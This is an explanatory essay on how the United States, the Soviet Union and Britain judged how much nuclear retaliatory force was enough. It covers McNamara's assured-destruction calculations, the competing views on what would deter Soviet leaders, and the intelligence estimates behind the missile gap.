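# Why nuclear rivals disagreed about how much retaliatory force was enough

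## Nuclear retaliation and the question of how much is enough

Nuclear deterrence is the attempt to prevent an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union both relied on it through most of the Cold War (late 1940s to 1991). Each government wanted enough nuclear force that the other would never find an attack worth launching, but they disagreed about how much force that took. Kristensen and Norris (2013), in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*, attribute to the two countries about 97 percent of the more than 125,000 warheads produced worldwide by 2013.

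Deterrence assumes that a government considering an attack weighs what it hopes to gain against the damage it expects in return, and holds back if that damage is bad enough. But an attacker who moves first can target the weapons that would carry out the retaliation. Strategists call an opening attack meant to disarm the enemy a first strike, and they use the word counterforce for any attack on weapons rather than cities. A second strike is the retaliation that the victim can still deliver afterwards. A country with a thousand bombers parked on a few airfields might have no second strike, because a first strike could destroy them all on the ground.

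A force's ability to survive an attack therefore matters at least as much as its size. *Hope Springs Eternal* (Milne, 2017), a dissertation on how nuclear rivals have seen their own vulnerability, defines a second-strike capability as forces that can survive an attack intended to disarm them fully and then hit back. Whether they can do so depends on the mix of weapon types, where they are based and how ready they are to launch. When both rivals have such forces, they are mutually vulnerable, meaning that each can devastate the other no matter which strikes first.

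### The weapons

Bombers were the first means of carrying nuclear weapons between continents. Commanders could recall a bomber after take-off, which made it useful in a crisis, but on the ground it was an easy target. Intercontinental ballistic missiles are land-based rockets. *US–USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces* (Norris and Cochran, 1997) defines their range as about 3,000 to 8,000 nautical miles. They arrive in roughly half an hour and cannot be recalled. Both countries kept many of theirs in silos, underground concrete shafts that protect a missile from anything but a very close hit. Concealment protects submarine-launched ballistic missiles, because an enemy cannot aim at a submarine it cannot find.

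In the 1970s both sides began to fit missiles with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, which let one missile carry several warheads and hit a different target with each. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks of that decade limited missiles but not warheads, so, as The Moscow Times recounts in *Russia Overtakes U.S. in Nuclear Warhead Deployment*, both governments could multiply their warheads without adding missiles. Multiple warheads also made a first strike look more promising. One missile with ten warheads might destroy several silos, so the side that fired first could hope to destroy more warheads than it used.

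Missile defence uses interceptors to try to destroy warheads in flight. The country that builds it sees it as a form of damage limitation, meaning any measure that reduces the harm a country would suffer in a nuclear war. To a rival it can look like part of a plan to attack, because defences that a full-scale first strike would overwhelm might work fairly well against retaliation by a force that had already lost most of its missiles.

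The United States and the Soviet Union kept similar weapons at different levels of readiness. Norris and Cochran estimate that the United States kept about two-thirds of its operational strategic (long-range) weapons on alert, ready for use within minutes. That share included nearly all the land-based missiles, about 60 percent of the submarines and 30 percent of the bombers. The Soviet Union kept more than 80 percent of its land-based missiles on alert but none of its bombers, because its planners expected to have time to launch or disperse them. Only 15 to 20 percent of its missile submarines were at sea at any moment, so a surprise attack would have caught most of them in port, though some could have fired while docked.

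### What deters, what seems enough, and what gets built

The question "how much is enough?" runs together three quantities that need separate names.

The deterrence threshold is the minimum expected retaliatory damage that would keep a particular rival from attacking. It is measured in damage rather than in number of weapons, and it depends on what the rival's leaders value, what they hope to win by war and what they fear will happen to them if they wait.

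A force is sufficient if its owner judges that it could still meet the rival's threshold after absorbing an attack. That judgement combines a guess about how the rival thinks with engineering estimates about the owner's own weapons.

The force a government builds may not match that judgement, because governments buy weapons for many reasons besides deterring an attack on the homeland.

A hypothetical example shows how widely estimates of a sufficient force can differ. Suppose a state believes that its rival would hold back if it expected 200 warheads to land on its territory. Suppose also that half of the state's force would survive a first strike, and that 80 percent of the surviving warheads would work and get past the defences. The state then needs 200 ÷ (0.5 × 0.8) = 500 warheads. The survival fraction is the share of the force that remains intact and can still receive a launch order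 after the enemy's attack. If the state's planners lower their estimate of it from one half to one tenth, the requirement rises to 2,500, even though nothing about the rival has changed. If the prospect of 20 warheads would really have been enough to make the rival hold back, the state would have needed a force of only 50 in the first case and 250 in the second.

The three quantities also differ in how well an outsider can know them. Satellites can photograph silos, submarines in port and bombers on a runway, but not the warheads inside a missile's nose cone. Norris and Cochran note that American intelligence agencies were never certain how many warheads the Soviet multiple-warhead missiles carried. There was still a definite number, which someone in Moscow knew.

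The threshold may have no definite value. It depends on the judgment of the rival's leaders, which can differ from one leader to the next and shift during a crisis, and they may never have put a number on it. Years without an attack do not show whether a tenth of the force would have been enough, only that the full force was large enough to deter that rival in those years or that the rival never meant to attack.

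### The arsenals from 1950 to 1990

| Year | American warheads | Soviet warheads (estimates) |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 299 | 5 |
| 1960 | 18,638 | 1,605 |
| 1967 (American peak) | 31,255 | 8,339 |
| 1980 | 24,104 | 30,062 |
| 1986 (Soviet peak) | 23,317 | about 40,000 |
| 1990 | 21,392 | 37,000 (older estimate, probably too high) |

The American figures are official figures from the U.S. Department of Energy. Those for the years up to 1961 come from *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*, and the later ones come from *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024).

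Nobody has published a comparable Soviet record. Most of the Soviet column follows a yearly table by the analysts Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen, which the Indian disarmament coalition CNDP reproduces in *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*. That table lists 45,000 Soviet warheads in 1986. By 2013 Norris and Kristensen had lowered their estimate to about 40,000, which the Union of Concerned Scientists cites in *Success in Cutting U.S. and Russian Nuclear Arsenals* (2015). The correction of about 5,000 is larger than the whole American stockpile of 3,748 in 2023. The 1990 entry predates the correction, so it is probably thousands too high as well.

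The overall trend is clear even with that much uncertainty. The United States had about sixty warheads for every Soviet one in 1950 and still had nearly four for every one in 1967. After that the American total fell gradually while the Soviet total kept rising, and the Soviet total passed the American one in about 1978.

A count of warheads is a crude measure, however. The American total includes short-range weapons for use on or near a battlefield, as well as inactive warheads in storage. For strategic weapons alone the order of the two countries could be reversed: the Defense Department figures that Norris and Cochran reprint show 9,200 American and 6,000 Soviet strategic warheads at the start of 1980, a year in which the Soviet Union was well ahead on the total. (Norris and Cochran think those official figures too low for both sides.)

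Warheads also differ in explosive power. The total yield of the American stockpile peaked in 1960 at about 20,500 megatons (one megaton equals the force of a million tons of TNT). By 1967 the stockpile had two-thirds more warheads but more than a third less total yield, because smaller warheads had replaced very large bombs. Our World in Data's *Nuclear Weapons* counts only the explosive power that the nuclear states could deliver in a first strike. It estimates that this power peaked worldwide in the early 1980s at more than 15,000 megatons, enough to destroy more than 40 percent of the urban land on Earth.

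### Thousands of weapons beyond a few hundred

For most of this period, American officials had estimates showing that retaliation would require far fewer warheads than they owned. The American stockpile passed 31,000 warheads in the 1960s. In the same decade, Defense Department analysts calculated what retaliation would do to the Soviet Union, and two of them, Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, later published the results in *How Much Is Enough?* The State Department's *Editorial Note*, from its Office of the Historian, summarises their figures. Two hundred one-megaton warheads, or the equivalent, would kill 21 percent of the Soviet population and destroy 72 percent of Soviet industry. This met the officials' standard of "assured destruction", which called for killing 20 to 25 percent of the population and destroying half of industry.

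Comparing 200 warheads with 31,000 exaggerates the excess. The 200 includes only warheads that reach their targets, so the United States would have to own more to allow for those destroyed in a Soviet attack, those that failed and those stopped by defences. Many of the 31,000 were battlefield weapons that could never have reached the Soviet interior. But a large gap remains after both corrections. Norris and Cochran estimate that at the end of 1989 the United States had about 7,250 strategic weapons on alert, some 36 times the 200, excluding everything in storage, in repair or on bombers that were not ready to fly.

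Other governments facing the Soviet Union settled for far less. *Nuclear Warhead Stockpiles*, a table on the Atomic Archive website, lists 350 warheads for Britain and 360 for France in 1985, when the Soviet Union had more than 38,000. This shows that a government could face the same enemy and settle for a few hundred warheads, but because both countries were allied with the United States, it does not prove that a few hundred would have been enough for a superpower standing alone. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) observe in *Status of World Nuclear Forces* that even now no nuclear-armed state apart from the United States and Russia sees a need for more than a few hundred.

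The standard of 20 to 25 percent was also an American opinion about what would deter Soviet leaders. According to the Office of the Historian, the Secretary of Defense arrived at it, and the President, Congress and apparently the public accepted it. Soviet leaders had their own ideas about what a nuclear war would involve and how to protect their country from one. Although the two governments had different ideas of how much was enough, both kept building far past the American analysts' figure.

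Part of the reason may be that neither government accepted that it would always be vulnerable. Milne concludes from American and Soviet archives that the technical basis for a durable balance, in which neither side could disarm the other, existed by the early to middle 1960s. Yet she finds no steady consensus in either country that mutual vulnerability would last. Each government kept trying to escape it by adding weapons or changing its plans for using them. A government with that aim has no reason to stop building weapons once its rival is deterred.

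## How American planners calculated a sufficient force

During the 1960s the Defense Department had a rule for when to stop buying weapons for retaliation. Robert McNamara, Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968, and analysts such as Enthoven and Smith first chose a level of damage that they thought would deter any deliberate Soviet attack. They then estimated how many warheads would have to explode over Soviet cities to cause it. Finally, they added enough weapons to make up for warheads that would not reach their targets, which gave the total the United States needed before a war began.

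In *Mutual Deterrence*, a speech in San Francisco, McNamara (1967) defined assured destruction as a highly reliable ability to inflict unacceptable damage on any attacker, even after a surprise first strike. He distinguished this requirement from damage limitation. In the Department of Defense's *Recommended FY 1966-1970 Programs for Strategic Offensive Forces*, a December 1964 memorandum to President Lyndon Johnson, he argued that the country had to meet the assured-destruction requirement in full, and that any offensive weapons beyond it had to justify their cost by reducing American losses in a war.

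### Choosing the level of damage

McNamara revised the required damage several times. *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson* (1963), by the budget director Kermit Gordon, reports that in November 1963 McNamara wanted to be able to destroy 150 cities, 30 percent of the Soviet population, half of Soviet industry, and the Soviet government and its control of the armed forces. By December 1964 he was asking for about a quarter of the population and more than two-thirds of industry. Arms Control Wonk's *Assured Destruction* (2011) gives the early population standard as 25 to 30 percent. A year later, in the Department of Defense's *Recommended FY 1967-71 Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1965), McNamara told Johnson that the U.S. government "cannot and need not" specify the necessary destruction precisely.

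In January 1968 McNamara again gave Congress a number, judging that the ability to destroy "one-fifth to one-fourth" of the Soviet population would deter. *An Analysis of "Assured Destruction"* (Boylan, Brennan and Kahn, 1972), a critique from the Hudson Institute, quotes this judgement. Enthoven and Smith later published the same standard with half of Soviet industry added.

The population share therefore fell over about four years, while the industrial share rose from a half to two-thirds and then returned to a half. McNamara wrote in 1964 that destruction on that scale would end the Soviet Union as a national society and would be "intolerable punishment to any industrialized nation". His argument was about industrial countries in general, so it would have produced the same percentages for any Soviet government, whatever its character.

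The 1964 percentages also closely match the target list. According to the memorandum, the 150 largest Soviet cities held 27 percent of the population and 69 percent of industrial capacity. McNamara's staff compared weapons by asking how many of each type it would take to attack about 150 cities, which they said held a quarter of the population and two-thirds of industry. The match suggests that the planners' idea of an intolerable loss depended a good deal on the targets available, though it does not prove that they took their standard from the list.

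### The damage curve

Planners next estimated the damage that a given number of warheads would do. Soviet industry was concentrated in the largest cities, the top ten of which held 25 percent of industrial capacity but only 8 percent of the people. The first warheads would therefore do most of the damage, and later ones would fall on smaller and smaller places. The table gives the department's 1964 estimates for one-megaton warheads, assuming a total population of 240 million. The last column, calculated from the second, gives the extra deaths for each additional hundred warheads.

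| Warheads arriving | Soviet deaths | Share of population | Share of population if the Soviet Union built fallout shelters nationwide | Share of industry destroyed | Extra deaths per additional 100 warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 million | 11% | 7% | 50% | 25 million |
| 200 | 46 million | 19% | 13% | 65% | 21 million |
| 400 | 68 million | 28% | 21% | 74% | 11 million |
| 800 | 94 million | 39% | 31% | 77% | 6.5 million |
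| 1,200 | 109 million | 45% | 36% | 79% | 3.8 million |
| 1,600 | 118 million | 49% | 39% | 80% | 2.3 million |

McNamara wrote of "rapidly diminishing returns" beyond about 400 warheads. Doubling an attack from 400 to 800 warheads would destroy only another 3 percent of Soviet industry, and past about 850 the United States would be aiming at towns of fewer than 20,000 people. In 1965 his department calculated the cost of its forces assuming they had to deliver the equivalent of 400 one-megaton warheads.

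The industrial curve bends sharply somewhere between 200 and 400 warheads, but the curve of deaths flattens gradually as each additional hundred warheads kills fewer people than the hundred before. Someone who cared only about population could have defended stopping at 200 or at 800 equally well. Interpolating between the table's rows gives about 330 warheads for the 1964 standard of killing a quarter of the population, or about 560 if the Soviet Union built shelters for everyone.

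Later estimates suggested that fewer warheads would be enough. The Office of the Historian reports that Enthoven and Smith calculated that 100 arriving warheads would kill about 37 million people, 15 percent of the Soviet population, and destroy 59 percent of industry. With 200 warheads, the figures rose to 21 percent of the population and 72 percent of industry, which met the later standard. McNamara was still using twice that number in his San Francisco speech of September 1967, when he said 400 warheads would destroy more than a third of the population and half of industry.

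These figures are inconsistent. Destroying half of Soviet industry takes 400 warheads in the speech and fewer than 100 in Enthoven and Smith's estimate. The figures changed over these years partly because the department changed how it measured industry. In 1965 it stopped using an index that gave weight to war-support industries, which were clustered in a few places, and used gross industrial product instead. By the new measure, the same attack on the same factories destroyed a smaller share of Soviet industry.

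### Working back to the force

McNamara's 1964 memorandum lists four factors that decide how many of a country's warheads arrive. The alert rate is the share of the force that can respond at once to an order. The pre-launch survival rate is the share of those alert weapons that comes through the enemy's attack in working order. Reliability is the probability that a weapon launches, flies as planned and detonates, and penetration is the probability that it gets past the defences. If planners count a weapon that is not on alert as lost, the alert rate becomes part of the survival fraction, and the calculation is:

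**force needed = warheads that must arrive ÷ (survival fraction × reliability × share that penetrates defences)**

The rates in this example are invented but plausible. If 70 percent of the force survives, 80 percent of the survivors work and 90 percent of those get through, about half of the original force arrives (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.504). A country that needs 400 weapons to arrive must therefore have 794. With somewhat more pessimistic rates of 50, 70 and 70 percent, the product falls to 0.245 and the requirement rises to 1,633. The required force more than doubles, although each rate falls by less than a third.

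The department's own estimates also depended on what it assumed about Soviet forces. Its analysts calculated that attacking the 150 cities with only Minuteman, the main American land-based missile, would require 540 launchers under the conditions they expected. It would require 950 if the Soviet Union put missile defences around 15 cities and aimed 300 of its own missiles at the Minuteman silos. The five-year cost would rise from $2.6 billion to $4.5 billion.

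Planners also built in smaller allowances. A document held by the National Security Archive shows that they assigned only six targets to each flight of ten Minuteman missiles, because they assumed the missiles would be 70 percent reliable. That meant 1.67 missiles in the inventory for every target.

Planners divided by these rates to find how many missiles they needed, so each equal drop in the assumed rates added more to the cost than the last. In 1965 McNamara's staff estimated the cost of the extra missiles they would need if the force proved less effective than planned. The extra missiles would cost $0.8 billion if effectiveness fell to 80 percent of the expected level, $2 billion at 60 percent, $4.5 billion at 40 percent, and $12 billion at 20 percent. The drop from 40 to 20 percent therefore added $7.5 billion, about nine times as much as the drop from 100 to 80 percent.

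Which missile was cheaper also depended on how many would survive an attack. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, a paper prepared for the 1968 budget, compared the ten-year cost of a thousand pounds of payload on Minuteman and on Polaris, the submarine-launched missile. Owning that payload cost $4.5 million on Minuteman and $14.2 million on Polaris. When McNamara counted only payload that was on alert, worked and survived a heavy Soviet attack, the cost was $62 million on Minuteman and $31.8 million on Polaris. His figures imply that about a tenth of the alert Minuteman force would survive such an attack, along with all of the Polaris missiles at sea.

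### How much pessimism to buy

McNamara held that security depended on "assuming a worst plausible case", and this assumption affected the size of the force more than the choice of percentages did. Gordon pointed this out to Johnson in December 1963, using McNamara's own tables for 1969. Under expected conditions, bombers and submarines would kill half of the Soviet population and destroy 57 percent of industry without a single Minuteman. Under pessimistic conditions, the same forces would kill only 17 percent of the population and destroy 30 percent of industry, and it took 950 Minuteman missiles to raise those figures to 29 and 50 percent, almost exactly the standard of the day. On those figures, assured destruction required the Minuteman programme only under pessimistic conditions.

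Earlier that year Carl Kaysen, a White House national security aide, had asked, "How much 'assurance' of how much destruction is enough?" In a comment on the Pentagon's plans, published by the Office of the Historian, he observed that the gloomy case combined six unfavourable assumptions, among them a larger and more accurate Soviet missile force, less reliable American missiles, and Soviet shelters and missile defences. He supposed that each of these was as likely as the expected outcome, which was already ungenerous to the department's estimates. The chance of all six together was then one in 64, or less than 2 percent.

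The figure of one in 64 is correct only if the six misfortunes are independent, and some of them probably were not. A Soviet government determined to prepare for war might well have built more missiles, better missiles and shelters at the same time, which would have made the combined chance higher than Kaysen's figure. Even with the right probability, McNamara could not have used the formula to answer Kaysen's question of how small a risk was worth paying to remove. Kaysen thought the department's arguments for 1,200 Minuteman missiles could, with slight changes of emphasis, justify 950. McNamara finally chose 1,000, taking into account what Congress would accept.

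By 1967 the United States had far more weapons than even the 400-warhead figure required. McNamara told an audience in San Francisco that year that the forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, averaging over a megaton each.

### A cut-off without a threshold

The flattening curve gave McNamara's planners a clear point at which to stop adding warheads. The curve showed how much damage American warheads would do to Soviet cities, but not how Soviet leaders would weigh that damage, so planners could not tell from it how much would deter them.

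Let D(n) be the damage that n arriving warheads would do, and let F(d) be the probability that the prospect of damage d would deter Soviet leaders. The probability that n warheads would deter them is then F(D(n)). One more warhead raises this probability by roughly F′(D(n)) × D′(n), the increase in probability per unit of extra damage multiplied by the extra damage the warhead would do. The Defense Department had worked out D′ in detail from a list of cities and the effects of weapons, but it relied on the judgement of the Secretary of Defense for F.

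Even planners who knew nothing about F still had a good reason not to go far beyond the bend, because once D′ is close to zero, another warhead adds almost nothing to deterrence whatever Soviet leaders are like. But the flattening gave them no reason to go as far as the bend. If the loss of ten cities would have been enough to deter Soviet leaders, every warhead that had to arrive after roughly the tenth was unnecessary. And if those leaders would have accepted the loss of a third of their people in some desperate crisis, 400 warheads would have failed to deter them, however little damage the next 400 would have added for their cost.

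### The case for a far lower threshold

McGeorge Bundy was national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson while McNamara was making these calculations. In 1969, out of office, he argued in the article "To Cap the Volcano" that strategists had lost touch with how political leaders think. In the central passage, which Boylan and colleagues reproduce, he wrote that any real political leader would see beforehand that a choice costing his country one city to one hydrogen bomb was "a catastrophic blunder". He thought that losing ten cities would be worse than anything in history and that losing a hundred was unthinkable. He meant this to apply to Moscow as much as to Washington.

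In the department's census, the largest Soviet city held about 7 million people, or 3 percent of the population. The ten largest held 20 million, and the hundred largest held 59 million, or 24 percent. The hundred-city attack that Bundy called unthinkable would therefore hit cities with about as many people as McNamara had treated as the minimum loss he should threaten. If ten bombs were enough to deter, the force would need 20 weapons at the optimistic rates in the worked example and 41 at the pessimistic ones.

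Harold Brown, who had been Secretary of the Air Force under Johnson, took the opposite view the same year. He argued that what a leader finds unacceptable depends on what there is to gain. Soviet leaders might accept heavy casualties in a major European crisis if they believed that the United States would cease to exist while their own country recovered and dominated the industry of Europe. Brown concluded that deterrence would be thorough only if Soviet leaders expected to come out of a war with the weaker military position and no advantage in surviving population and industry.

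Brown is right that the stakes matter, and Bundy's scale leaves them out. But Brown's test compares one side's outcome with the other's, so each increase in Soviet forces raises the American requirement, and no fixed number of weapons is ever sufficient. His example also depends on a Soviet leader being confident of recovering from a nuclear war, a belief that Bundy thought no responsible politician would hold. Neither man's argument, as Boylan and colleagues quote it, rests on evidence of what Soviet leaders thought.

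Bundy had sounded different in office. In April 1964 he wrote that the presidents of the nuclear age had all refused to limit American strength by "any absolute concept of what is enough", and that strategic superiority had been valuable for peace. According to a staff summary, *Memorandum from Maj. Smith to Gen. Taylor*, McNamara had rejected "minimum deterrence" in 1961 because deterrence might fail, and the United States would then need to strike military targets. That is a reason to own more weapons for damage limitation, but it does not challenge Bundy's estimate of what deters.

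Bundy and McNamara also counted different things, Bundy the cities lost and McNamara the share of the population killed. Boylan and colleagues cite a 1971 newspaper column by Joseph Alsop, who had heard from the physicist Eugene Wigner that American weapons no longer held more than five million Russians at risk. This low figure fits their argument that the Soviet Union could evacuate its cities before a war. When McNamara, by then out of office, learned of the estimate, he reportedly answered, "If true, it's not enough." Five million was about 2 percent of the Soviet population, too few by his own standard. Evacuation would have changed Bundy's count much less, because a city destroyed while empty would still be lost.

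### The case for a far higher one

Ten years before Bundy's article, two analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the Air Force, had disputed the idea that deterrence was easy. In *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, Wohlstetter and Rowen (1959) criticised advocates of "minimum deterrence", who seemed to think that the prospect of about ten million Soviet dead would be enough. Wohlstetter and Rowen pointed out that the Soviet Union had lost more than twice that number in the Second World War and had recovered.

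Wohlstetter and Rowen's main argument was that deterrence is "a matter of comparative risks", which did not depend on Soviet leaders being callous. A leader considering an attack compares the retaliation with what he fears will happen if he holds back, and in a bad enough crisis he may fear that the United States is about to strike first. They imagined a choice between a high probability of ten million dead and a strong likelihood of an American first strike that would kill as many as 150 million. They suggested several ways such a crisis could arise, including a catastrophic Soviet defeat in a regional war and a revolt in Eastern Europe that the West might support.

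If a Soviet leader counts only deaths, attacking seems better to him when R, the deaths from American retaliation, is smaller than the expected deaths from waiting. Those are q × 150 million, where q is the probability he assigns to the United States striking first if he waits. If R is ten million, he attacks once q passes about 7 percent. If R is 60 million, a quarter of the population, q has to pass 40 percent. Even the 118 million deaths that the department expected from 1,600 warheads would not deter a leader who thought an American attack more than about 79 percent likely. No number of warheads therefore deters in every crisis, and Wohlstetter and Rowen agreed that no guaranteed deterrent exists. They put the requirement at "many times ten million" deaths and an economic setback lasting at least a generation.

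The argument's weak point is that q depends partly on American forces. A larger arsenal raises R, but if it can also destroy Soviet missiles on the ground, it gives Soviet leaders more reason to expect a first strike. If R rose from 60 to 90 million while q rose from 40 to 60 percent, the leader would be as close to attacking as before. Wohlstetter and Rowen conceded that any attempt to limit the damage of a war also "in some degree, invites it". They thought the danger tolerable because a competent Soviet government could still kill 40 or 50 million Americans after an American first strike, and no president would lightly start a war knowing that.

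That answer depends on Soviet leaders believing that the United States would be unwilling to lose 40 million people. Yet under the original argument, American planners must assume that the same leaders might think an American first strike very likely. Both can be true in different crises, but planners who prepare for Soviet leaders who fear a first strike have to consider the cause of that fear. If the cause is the size and accuracy of American forces, the United States may deter those leaders more easily with fewer weapons that can strike Soviet silos and more that can survive at sea.

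Wohlstetter and Rowen had a stronger argument when they complained that calculations of "overkill" usually ignored the difference between striking first and striking back. McNamara's later calculations directly addressed this difference by including the fraction of weapons expected to survive a first strike.

### The British threshold for the same rival

Britain faced the same Soviet leaders but chose a very different number. According to Scottish CND's *Unacceptable Damage* (2012), Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee set two alternative standards of unacceptable damage in 1962, the destruction of five Soviet cities or of twenty, both including Moscow. During the 1960s and 1970s, the British benchmark became what officials called the Moscow criterion. RUSI's *Britain's Deterrent and the 'Moscow Criterion'* describes it as the ability to strike the Soviet capital alone and with relative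 certainty.

This choice meant that very few warheads had to arrive, but it made each one less likely to get through, because the Soviet Union was building its missile defences around Moscow. Suppose that five warheads must arrive from a submarine that no enemy can find, and that 80 percent of them work. If 90 percent get past the defences, Britain needs seven warheads; if only 10 percent do, it needs 63. In a document that the National Security Archive has published, an aide to Henry Kissinger recorded that the British wanted assured penetration of the Moscow defences in "an extreme 'go it alone scenario'". The problem was serious enough that the Chiefs of Staff recommended changing the Polaris force's targets in 1975–76, before Britain had finished modifying the missiles. Stoddart's *Maintaining the 'Moscow Criterion'* examines this proposal.

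A lower British threshold may have been correct. Soviet leaders stood to gain less from destroying Britain than from destroying the United States, so a smaller loss might have deterred them. The intelligence committee made a related argument when it set the five-city standard. It reasoned that Britain could aim to leave the Soviet Union weaker relative to the United States, and that this prospect might deter an attack on Britain even if the Soviet Union would survive the retaliation. A British military study group, the Joint Interservice Group for the Study of All-out War, instead calculated what would cause the breakdown of the Soviet Union. It arrived at several hundred weapons, roughly the same range as McNamara's 400, but the Ministry of Defence never tried to buy that many.

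## How uncertain intelligence produced the missile gap

The survival fraction in the Defense Department's formula depended on how many missiles the Soviet Union could fire at American bases. Between 1957 and 1961 nobody in Washington knew that number, and nearly everyone who estimated it guessed far too high. Intelligence officers expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by 1961, when the United States would have a few dozen and would still depend mainly on bombers. Politicians and journalists called this expected Soviet lead the missile gap, but in mid-1961 the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missile launchers.

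### From a bomber gap to a missile gap

The alarm over missiles grew out of an earlier one over bombers. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a collection by Bird and Bird for the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), reprints the journalist Fred Kaplan's account of the earlier alarm. American attachés counted 28 Bison heavy bombers at a Moscow air show in July 1955, and Air Force intelligence assumed that about twice as many existed. Its analysts combined that guess with the Bison factory's floor space, assumed a second shift of workers and a second factory, and projected about 500 bombers by the early 1960s. The projection looked right because American targeting studies had estimated that the Soviet Union would need roughly 500 bombers for a full attack.

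CIA economists then examined the tail numbers in photographs of the Bison bombers. They found numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. They concluded that the factory was building the bombers in batches of five, while the Air Force had assumed batches of ten.

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. U.S. intelligence agencies could now explain the absence of the bombers they had predicted as a switch to missiles, without reconsidering whether Soviet leaders wanted such a large force. According to Kaplan, Air Force intelligence essentially replaced the word "bombers" with "ICBMs" and kept the figure of 500.

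In November 1957 the Gaither committee, a panel appointed by President Eisenhower, completed a secret report that soon reached the newspapers. Eisenhower had wanted a second opinion on early warning and on protecting civilians, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. The committee warned of a coming year of maximum danger, when a Soviet surprise attack might leave the United States unable to retaliate in strength. In the John F. Kennedy Presidential Library's panel discussion *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, Kaplan recalled that the committee's year of maximum danger was 1961.

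Such an attack would require enough missiles to hit the airfields of the Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bomber force, even if the Soviet Union had no lead in numbers. The agencies later estimated how many launchers the Soviet Union would need for different targets in the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). About 50 would let it hit the 25 largest American metropolitan areas. About 100 would give it a moderate chance of severely damaging the bomber bases, and about 200 would extend that to lightly protected missile sites. Attacking the hardened silos that the United States planned for 1963 onwards would take several thousand.

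### The estimates beside the launchers

The agencies set out their agreed view in National Intelligence Estimates, which also recorded dissents. The table compares the main estimates with the number of launchers that CIA analysts later established. The 1957 and 1958 figures count missiles, and the later figures count missiles on launchers.

| Date of estimate | Main projection | Dissenting or separate views | Launchers that existed |
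|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Could have 500 between mid-1960 and mid-1961 | Little dispute yet | 4 in mid-1960 and mid-1961 |
| 1958 | Could have 100 in 1959 or 1960, and 500 in 1961 or 1962 | Little dispute yet | 4 in mid-1961, 38 in mid-1962 |
| February 1960 | 140–200 in mid-1961 | Army and Navy about 140; Air Force 185; State Department and Joint Staff towards 200 | 4 |
| August 1960 | CIA: 150 in mid-1961, 400 in mid-1963 | Army and Navy 50, then 200; Air Force 200, then 700 | 4, then 91 |
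| June 1961 | 50–100 in mid-1961 | Army and Navy "a few"; State Department 75–125; Air Force at least 120 | 4 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 at that time; 75–125 in mid-1963 | Air Force about 50 in mid-1961, about 250 in mid-1963 | 4 in mid-1961, 91 in mid-1963 |

The December 1957 dates come from the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), which contains a 1968 review by the CIA officer Howard Stoertz. Kaplan gives later dates, citing a November 1957 estimate of 500 missiles by the end of 1962, or a year earlier if the Soviet Union rushed. The February 1960 figures are in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*. The August 1960 figures combine the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid–1965* with a CIA memorandum, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

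Counts of the actual Soviet force differ slightly. The Arms Control Association counts two deployed missiles at the end of 1960, while the CIA's analysts count four launchers. The association also finds that the United States never had fewer deployed intercontinental missiles than the Soviet Union during the supposed gap.

### What Soviet factories could build

In 1957 and 1958 US intelligence agencies estimated how many missiles the Soviet Union could build if it chose to. Critics of Eisenhower then compared that number with the number the United States planned to build, which made the American position look worse than it was. In January 1960 Defense Secretary Thomas Gates told Congress that he now had an estimate of what the Soviet Union probably would do.

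The new figures still depended on assumptions about factory output. Bird and Bird also reprint a formerly secret history by the CIA analysts Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, who found that the low end of the 1960 range was based on the output of one plant and the high end on the output of two. Even in June 1961 the agencies did not know which plant was making the missiles. They reasoned that a single large factory could produce 10 to 15 a month at its peak, enough to supply the armed forces with 125 to 200 by mid-1961.

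The design of the first Soviet intercontinental missile, the SS-6, held the programme back, rather than any limit on production. The SS-6 was about twice as bulky as the American Atlas, needed a railway line and a large permanent base, and could not stay fuelled for long. Until 1961, American analysts took continued SS-6 tests as a sign that the Soviet Union meant to deploy it widely. In the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, the agencies eventually concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few and wait for a smaller successor.

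Some evidence had pointed to a small programme. In November 1958 a panel of missile engineers expected the Soviet Union to have carried out 30 to 40 long-range tests by the following July, but it had done only 25 by August 1959. Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's missile analysts, worked out from American experience that a force of 500 missiles would need up to 500,000 construction workers, and nobody could find signs of work on that scale. In August 1960 the head of Army intelligence objected that his colleagues were dismissing such negative evidence as insufficient. He thought this led to "unrealistic over-estimation".

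### What the cameras had not seen

American U-2 spy planes began flying over the Soviet Union in 1956. Eisenhower stopped the flights for sixteen months at the height of the missile gap controversy, and they ended for good when Soviet forces shot down a U-2 in May 1960. The planes had photographed the main test ranges but not most of the places where the Soviet Union might have based missiles. By June 1961 analysts had studied about 100 suspected sites without confirming any. According to Day's *Of myths and missiles*, Air Force officers answered that the missiles could be in areas no plane had covered.

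Even patchy photography that found no missile bases was evidence against a large force, although it could not rule out a small one. Suppose that photographs cover a share c of the likely territory, that the bases are scattered at random, and that analysts recognise every base they photograph. The chance of missing all n bases is then (1 − c)ⁿ. In June 1961 the agencies thought that a force of 50 to 100 launchers would occupy 10 to 15 bases. If the photographs covered a fifth of the territory, analysts would have about a 7 percent chance of missing all of 12 bases, but an 80 percent chance of missing a single one. If they covered half, the chance of missing all 12 would fall to about one in 4,000.

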